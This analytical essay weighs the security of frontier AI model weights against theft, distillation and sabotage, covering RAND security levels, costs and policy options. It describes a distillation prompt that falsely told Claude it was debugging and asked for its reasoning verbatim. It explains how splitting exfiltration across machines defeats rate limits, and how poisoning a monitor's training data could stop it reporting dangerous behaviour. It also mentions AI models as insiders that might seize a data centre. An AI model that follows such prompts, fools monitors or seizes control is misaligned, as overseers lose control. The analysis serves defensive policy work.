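Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best open-weight model would have been roughly level with the frontier. This test was generous, because the open-weight model had to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the scores. Requiring it to have the higher estimated score raises the average lag to six months.

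Closed models may lead open-weight models by more than six months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, possibly because their developers concentrate on public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

AISI reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it roughly matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI gave the network results less weight because it had fewer of them. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. On Epoch AI's general index,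 the gap had grown slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

These figures come from models that followers have already matched, so they can't show how long Mythos or GPT-5.5 would stay ahead. Those two made large jumps in hacking in April 2026, and AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. That May, Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important general tests but, The Decoder reported, had much weaker hacking results. A developer can therefore rival the leaders on general tests and still be much further behind in one dangerous capability.

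Scores can also exaggerate how useful a follower's model is. DeepSeek's R1 caused alarm in January 2025 because it seemed to rival the best American models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Leads among the top closed developers are shorter still. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out within eight weeks of one another in early 2026, and their scores from Epoch AI differ by at most half a point. A company several months ahead of every Chinese developer may therefore be only weeks ahead of an American rival.

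### Why followers arrive so soon

The formula predicts that a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget will arrive 15 to 25 months after the leader. Costs would have to fall about fiftyfold a year to shorten that delay to seven months, and a thousandfold a year to shorten it to four.

Followers may have larger budgets than the example assumes. A company with half the leader's budget would catch up in five to eight months, which is close to what AISI measured. But Z.ai, the company that developed GLM-5.2, had much less than half. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI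 as China.

Comparing total spending can mislead, because the leader also pays for experiments, failed attempts and customers' use of its models. A follower that knows what worked can spend more of its money on one good training run. But the difference between individual models is also large. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if GPT-5 used only a third as much computation as estimated, efficiency would have had to improve more than fifteenfold a year to explain such close scores.

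Using more computation doesn't guarantee a lead. xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 86 times as much computation as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower, at 147.4, though the 86-fold estimate is speculative too. Followers catch up quickly partly because they use computation better, and probably also because they learn a lot from the leaders.

### Independent work, hiring and publication

A rival can learn that something is possible by seeing that someone has done it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of that reasoning from users and didn't publish the details of its training method. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had a similar ability. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so R1 may not be purely independent work. Whether or not the allegation is true,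 better security for o1's weights would have made no difference.

DeepSeek also published a detailed account of its method, which helped every other developer trying to catch up. The leading closed companies, by contrast, had become much more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. They conclude that efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies.

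A researcher who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer months of work without taking any files, and protecting model weights would not prevent this. Employers in California generally cannot legally bar staff from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped to create ChatGPT. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, less than three points below the best score then listed. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so hiring does not fully explain that score.

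### Distillation

A developer can distil a rival's model using only the access that the rival sells to its customers. Google has complained that one actor sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it worked, according to Fast Company Middle East. In April 2026, TechRadar's *We will be taking action to protect American innovation* reported on a White House memo that accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In September, three US security agencies accused six companies based in China of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

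China rejected the accusations and promised countermeasures if the United States used them as a pretext to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Anthropic has published some of the prompts it caught. In one, the sender told Claude that it was in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning character for character. It's hard to think of an innocent reason to send many prompts like that, so someone was probably trying to copy Claude. But it is much less clear how much distillation contributed to any Chinese model. The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and the practice isn't limited to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data for its own model.

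Withheld models offer a way to find out how much distillation helps followers catch up. In April 2026, only Anthropic's chosen partners could query Mythos Preview. If followers take much longer to match it than they took to match models on general sale, distillation was probably speeding them up. Anthropic began selling a successor in June, which ended the test, so even a careful comparison might not show how much distillation helps.

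Protecting the weights doesn't stop distillation. To limit it, Anthropic has banned accounts, blocked some organisations' addresses and made its models summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full. But copiers can still buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with the model, and intermediaries resell access in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. Refusing to sell access to the model would work much better, but would cost the developer most of its income.

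### Open release and theft

A company can also give a capability away by publishing a model's weights. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b more than nine points lower than GPT-5, so OpenAI gave away an older level of ability and kept its lead. Publishing weights also makes it less valuable to secure any closed model of similar ability.

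A thief gets the leader's best work immediately, including models that nobody can yet distil. If open-weight models match a closed model four to seven months after its release, stealing it on release day puts the thief about that far ahead. If Kokotajlo's guess of a three-to-nine-month delay before announcement is also right, a thief who took the model as soon as it was finished would be seven to 16 months ahead of anyone waiting for a free equivalent. Weight security is therefore most useful before release, when the other ways of copying a model are weakest.

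Weights have leaked before. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted it online for anyone to download. A year later an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. In both cases people outside the company already had copies, so nobody had to break in.

The documented thefts from leading developers involve information instead:

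- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details about GPT-4, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* recounts.
- A jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* says that he uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account while building AI companies in China.
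- In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to The Indian Express, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. He has not been convicted.

Protecting model weights would not have prevented any of these thefts. Ding had access through his job, and the hacker found details about GPT-4 in ordinary messages between colleagues. Preventing such thefts requires limiting what each employee can see.

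### Why so few known thefts is weak evidence of safety

No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because thefts can easily stay secret. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. A company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet, since the news could alarm customers and investors. OpenAI told its staff about the 2023 hack, but the public learned of it only when a newspaper reported it in July 2024. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would probably use it in secret, since publishing it would reveal the theft.

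Hearing of no thefts is weaker evidence that none has happened if most thefts would stay hidden. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. If four in five such thefts would stay hidden, hearing of none should lower that estimate only to 44 per cent. If only one in five would stay hidden, the estimate should fall to 17 per cent.

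The developers' defences give little reason to think that a capable state would have failed. In December 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reported that assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. But states may not have tried very hard. A government that expects to have a similar model within months may not want to reveal its best hacking methods by stealing one. Few known thefts could therefore mean good defences, undetected thefts or low demand, and only good defences would be a reason to worry less about the next model.

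### What the atomic spies achieved

Atomic espionage is a useful test because historians now know much of what the spies took and when the Soviet Union got its bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began passing secrets to Moscow in 1941 while working on the British bomb project. He moved to the United States in late 1943 and to Los Alamos in 1944. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions.

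Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, told the Soviets about implosion independently of Fuchs. Implosion uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until a chain reaction starts. David Greenglass, a machinist there, supplied rough sketches of some parts. Their reports helped the Soviets check what Fuchs had told them, which mattered because Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the Soviet project, suspected that the Americans were planting false information.

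The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. Beria had insisted on using the American design first because it was known to work. Soviet physicists already had ideas for a better design, and in 1951 they tested a bomb that was lighter and nearly twice as powerful.

The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that it saved at least 18 months. The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years. On Holloway's estimate, it would have lasted five or six without the spies, so espionage shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

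Besides lacking bomb designs, the Soviet Union was desperately short of uranium, and its engineers had to build reactors and chemical plants before they had any plutonium for a bomb. At the end of the war, Soviet teams found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, estimated that this saved about a year, so captured material may have helped almost as much as the spies did. The US government also published an official account of its own project in August 1945, which left out how the bomb worked but revealed which methods of making bomb material had succeeded.

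Chips are roughly to AI what uranium was to the atomic bomb. A government that steals a model still needs chips to run it, and the fewer it has, the fewer copies it can run. But it doesn't need to build anything like a plutonium plant first. The Soviets took four more years to make a bomb from the instructions Fuchs gave them, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can test it the same day.

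A stolen model also becomes outdated much faster than a bomb design. The Soviet Union could have used Fuchs's information for decades, while a model that is several months ahead will probably have free equivalents within a year. Training techniques are closer to what Fuchs took, because a thief can use them to build its own next model. That supports Aschenbrenner's view that developers should protect their techniques sooner than their weights. Techniques are also harder to protect, because a trusted colleague who needs to know them for work can leak them, as Fuchs did with bomb secrets.

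The atomic case also shows how badly a leader can misjudge its lead. Weeks before the Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Fuchs confessed only in January 1950, after American codebreakers had found evidence against him in old Soviet messages. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, partly because a trial could have exposed the codebreaking, and the public didn't learn what he had done until the 1990s. At the time of the test, anyone who judged Los Alamos's security by the spies publicly known would have thought it far better than it was.

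## How secure the leading developers are and how much more security is worth

A developer can't judge its security by the thefts it knows about, so it has to look at its defences. RAND defines five security levels by the attackers a system should stop, and lists the measures it thinks a company would need to stop them.

### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

At SL3, a company assumes an attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee or through an employee's computer. It therefore lets fewer people reach the weights and gives the rest only limited ways of using them. The table shows how the main requirements in RAND's 2024 study become stricter.

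| Level | Storage of the weights | Access to the weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Central, restricted stores on dedicated machines | Through software that makes copying difficult | Two |
| SL4 | Isolated stores, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | Through specialised hardware, with other devices banned nearby | Four |
| SL5 | A network with no outside connection, except for copies in use by customers | Under supervision for everyone | Eight |

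SL3 should stop groups like Lapsus$, which broke into Nvidia in 2022. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, says the group got in by tricking people and didn't need any previously unknown software flaws.

States have more ways to break into a company. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole designs for the American F-35 fighter by starting with less secure companies that worked on it. At SL4, a company therefore checks all its hardware and software much more strictly, and even vets its investors. At SL5, it uses only software and hardware that it makes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. It also accepts some breakdowns, since engineers can't plug in an outside device to find the fault if the isolated network fails.

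The limit on how fast data can leave relies on a model's weights being much larger than its answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and one group of machines sends each of 1,000 customers 50 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, the machines need to send only 200 kilobytes a second. If hardware enforces that limit, a thief who took over the whole connection would need nearly four months to copy the model. But a thief who controlled 100 such groups, each sending out a different part, could finish in just over a day.

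Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The experts disagreed even more about SL4 and SL5 as a whole. Their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no defence would ever seriously hinder the most capable states. If either extreme is right, going beyond SL3 would achieve very little.

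### How far the leading companies have got

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) defines SL3 as a set of 262 controls. RAND adapted them from a catalogue published by the US standards agency NIST, and chose them to block 31 kinds of attack that criminals or insiders could plausibly carry out. It expects that a company could introduce them in stages over six to 12 months.

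According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

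Anthropic had already admitted much of this. Gupta reports that in August the company said its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced methods. It also said it didn't think any leading developer had reached the necessary level of security. This is better evidence than the unnamed sources' claims, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

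Politis' *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* reports both companies' replies to the Financial Times. OpenAI said protecting its models was a core priority and pointed to its several layers of defence, some of which use AI. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more and said protecting advanced models was a matter of national security. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Politis reported.

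Progress seems to have been slow. In February 2024 Ladish guessed that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, thought in May that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. If these informal estimates are roughly right, the leading companies advanced less than one level in almost three years. In the same period their models became able to find thousands of software flaws.

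The companies did hire security staff. Ladish says Anthropic's team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024. But in May 2024 RAND listed several important protections that were not yet widely used, such as keeping all copies of the weights in a few monitored systems. It thought companies could put these in place within a year. Companies that still fall short of SL3 after two and a half years have probably prioritized other work, although a company that is growing very fast is also harder to secure than a stable one.

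### What stronger protection costs

Nobody can buy SL5 yet. RAND said in 2024 that companies would need new equipment, such as an AI version of the security chips in phones, which protect secrets even when a hacker controls the rest of the phone. Ladish reported RAND's estimate that the necessary research might take up to five years. He said he didn't know enough to judge the estimate but hoped it was wrong.

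Others have set earlier targets. Thiergart helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. In 2025 the group aimed to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, though she thought they needed it in one or two. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version with 43 controls, sets a target of 2028 or 2029 and begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these need the most planning. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for facilities that would run finished models at SL5, using devices that let data travel in only one direction. These are all plans, so they give little evidence that the work will be finished on time.

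Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he warned that he had no well-calibrated estimate.

A leading company that moved a third of its spending from computation to security could easily lose its lead. If a rival had the same budget and made no such change, and training costs fell between threefold and sixfold a year, the company would end up about three to four and a half months behind, according to the formula used earlier for followers with smaller budgets. In early 2026 the top American companies were only weeks apart.

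Stronger security has drawbacks besides its cost. Rosen told the Financial Times that the necessary changes, such as isolating systems and limiting employees' access, could slow the development of AI models. Thiergart thinks that dividing staff into closed groups, as secret government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much for the industry to accept. She adds that government security clearance takes too long, and that AI companies depend heavily on foreign engineers whom they couldn't replace.

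Very strict security could hurt safety researchers more than most of their colleagues, because much of their work involves experiments on the newest model, which a company guards most closely. They might have to wait for permission to run each experiment, and they would hear less about what other teams had found. People who study the inside of a model would have a particular problem, because their results can contain a lot of information about its weights. Anthropic's case for building at the frontier relied on safety researchers having access to the strongest models, so restricting that access would remove part of the benefit.

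Better tools could reduce how much strict security slows safety research. RAND thinks well-designed software for working with model weights would let more people do research without being able to copy the weights. Strict security also slows capabilities research, so safety research doesn't necessarily fall further behind. It is most likely to fall behind when a company makes exceptions for product work but not for safety experiments.

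### Sabotage

A company that made its weights impossible to steal could still be sabotaged. A thief has to move terabytes of data out, which a company can prevent by letting very little data leave. But it can't limit incoming data in the same way, because it needs huge amounts to train its models, and a saboteur might need to alter only a small part of that data.

A company might use a simple, trusted model to monitor a more powerful one for dangerous behaviour. If a saboteur corrupted the examples used to train the monitor, the monitor might learn not to report that behaviour. An attacker could also try to undo the training that makes a powerful model behave well. If the company trusted that model, it would probably have fewer controls to catch the change.

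Thiergart expects rivals to have more reason for sabotage as AI takes over the work of improving AI. If progress then becomes very fast, a delay of a few weeks might lose a company the race for good, and a saboteur could cause that delay by making the company's models slightly worse without anyone noticing. She also wants companies to treat their own AI models as insiders that might try to take control of a data centre.

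RAND's 2024 study was about theft, so its security levels don't measure protection against most kinds of sabotage. This matters when deciding whether to protect a careless leader, because an attack that only slowed its work might reduce the danger, while disabling any leading developer's monitoring would increase it. Spending to protect the systems that keep a model under control is therefore safer than spending to protect the model's commercial value.

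### Why companies spend too little

A company pays the full cost of its security, but other people would bear much of the loss from a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that a security measure would cut the chance of theft from 50 to 20 per cent. On average, the measure would save the company $600 million and everyone else $6 billion. If it costs $1 billion, the company would lose an average of $400 million by buying it, even though society as a whole would gain $5.6 billion.

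Nevo gives an example in which the company loses almost nothing. A foreign government could plant a hidden weakness in an AI system and wait for a war to use it. Until then, the company's profits would not change.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Ladish thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but probably not to SL5. Nevo found that, in earlier versions of their policies, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no specific security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely.

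Careless companies probably underspend on security the most, because security, like safety, requires them to give up speed for other people's benefit. The worst company to have in the lead would then also be the easiest to steal from. Its security would also be cheap to improve, since it may still lack basic measures that a careful company took years ago.

### What more security is worth

The value of security depends on how dangerous the leader is, how dangerous a thief would be and how much security affects either of them. The numbers in the following example are invented. The leader causes a disaster with probability *r*. A thief who gets the model has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing one. Better security cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 20 per cent.

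The risk from theft is the chance of theft multiplied by the chance of disaster after a theft. It falls from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, so the total risk falls from 1 − 0.9(1 − *r*) to 1 − 0.96(1 − *r*).

| Leader | Total risk before | Total risk after | Leader's own risk at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (*r* = 5%) | 14.5% | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| Careless (*r* = 20%) | 28% | 23.2% | 25% |

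Security reduces the total risk by 5.7 percentage points if the leader is cautious and by 4.8 if it is careless, so the leader's caution again makes only a modest difference. If the same money would cut the chance of theft by 36 points rather than 30 at the careless company, the two investments would be equally good.

The last column matters more for a funder. Security could make the leader itself more dangerous, perhaps by slowing its safety research, hiding its mistakes from outsiders or encouraging it to race for a more valuable prize. Those effects would cancel the benefit of security if they raised the careless leader's own risk by a quarter, but they would have to more than double the cautious leader's.

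These margins shrink quickly if the security doesn't work well. If an expensive programme cut the chance of theft only from 50 to 45 per cent, a rise in the cautious leader's own risk from 5 to just 6 per cent would wipe out the gain. Experts who doubt that anything can stop a determined state are in effect predicting a similar result for SL5. SL3 is a better investment on this measure, because experts agree much more about what it requires and it should interfere less with research.

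A cautious leader could also lose its place by paying for security that its rivals do without. Suppose a company with a 20 per cent risk of causing a disaster takes the lead, and still faces a 50 per cent chance of theft. The total risk is then 28 per cent instead of 8.8 per cent. If the cautious leader's security spending created a 30 per cent chance of losing the lead in this way, the benefit of the security would disappear. That chance seems plausible when leads are only a few weeks long and the security programme might cost a third of the budget.

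### When theft would make things safer

In the example so far, a theft always adds risk because the leader carries on as before. But security could do harm if a theft replaced the leader with a more careful developer. Suppose the leader has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the thief still has a 20 per cent chance, and a theft would end the leader's project. Cutting the chance of theft from 50 to 20 per cent would then raise the total risk of disaster from 40 to 52 per cent, because the less careful developer would be more likely to stay in the lead.

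A theft might end the leader's project only some of the time. Let *d* be the chance that it does and *t* the thief's chance of causing a disaster. With probability *d*, only the thief's risk *t* remains. Otherwise both developers carry on, and the risk is *r* + *t* − *rt*. The average risk after a theft is therefore *t* + (1 − *d*)*r*(1 − *t*), and it is lower than *r* when

*r* > *t* / [1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *t*)].

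The table shows how dangerous the leader would have to be before a theft reduced the total risk.

| Chance that a theft ends the leader's project | If the thief's risk is 20% | If the thief's risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Above 20% | Above 5% |
| 50% | Above 33% | Above 10% |
| 25% | Above 50% | Above 17% |
| 10% | Above 71% | Above 34% |
| 0% | Never | Never |

Real thefts probably belong near the bottom of the table, because the owner keeps its own copy. To displace the leader, the thief would have to win its customers, persuade a government to close it down or become powerful enough to stop it. A leader that discovers a theft may also hurry because its lead has shrunk. The right-hand column also assumes an unusually careful thief. Ladish expects the opposite, because an actor desperate enough to steal a model is unlikely to follow the owner's plans for using it safely.

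Someone who thinks the leading developer is more likely than not to cause a disaster has better options than leaving its model unguarded. A government could stop the project or make the developer take precautions, and either would reduce the danger without exposing the model to theft.

### Who should pay, and on what conditions

Better protection can come from more voluntary spending by companies, shared industry standards, laws or direct help from the state. Each works differently depending on which developer leads.

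| Option | If the leader is careful | If the leader is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary spending | Protects a useful lead, but may also lose it | Probably too little |
| Shared standards | Make protection cheaper | Help only if the company adopts them |
| Legal duties | Make rivals accept the same delay | Force the company to protect its models, though not to make them safe |
| State help | Could offer the quickest route to SL5 | Strengthens the company unless the help has safety conditions |

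Voluntary security spending by one company also leaves its rivals' similar models exposed. If the spy in the earlier example had a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model from each of three companies, the chance of getting at least one would be about 88 per cent. If only one company cut its own risk of theft to 20 per cent, that figure would fall to 80 per cent. If all three did, it would fall to 49 per cent.

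Shared standards would make it easier for all three to act. Chaver, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), says that frontier developers adopted RAND's levels as a voluntary standard and refer to them in their safety policies. But few standards are detailed enough to put into law. She estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against catastrophic risks, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full-time. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought in 2019 that the field needed only three to 15 people, though Chaver's count covers a wider range of work. Turning SL4 into usable instructions would be a good first project for a funder's few specialists.

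RAND said in 2024 that its security levels weren't meant as legal requirements. Its 262 controls for SL3 are much closer to something an inspector could check. RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, to find ideas that might work in AI. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

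A legal duty is the best of the four options when nobody knows who will lead, because it covers careful and careless companies alike. It might help a careful company take the lead, if careless rivals had more security work to do and were slowed down more by it. But small developers might be unable to afford to comply, which would leave fewer companies with more power. A national law also wouldn't bind foreign rivals, so a strict one could reduce the country's lead.

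Reaching SL5 probably requires government involvement as well. Ladish points out that only intelligence agencies can test a company's defences as a hostile intelligence agency would, for example by placing a spy among its staff. He doesn't want governments to do the work alone, because many of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies, and hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI too. He also worries about a government having sole control of such a powerful technology.

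Nevo's proposal suits a government that can't predict who will lead. He wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years without yet requiring companies to use them. The work would start with small, highly secure data centres that could run advanced models but not train them. A developer that found a finished model too dangerous to keep in an ordinary data centre could move it to one of these. The government would own the full-scale facilities that followed.

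Ownership would let the government set conditions. It could refuse space to any developer that hadn't tested its model properly or wouldn't admit outside evaluators. Thiergart suggests smaller rewards for better security, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules, and a government could attach safety conditions to those too. Without conditions, public money could help a reckless company keep its lead. The government would have to set them before it housed a company's model, because once it depended on the model, it would find it hard to turn the company away.
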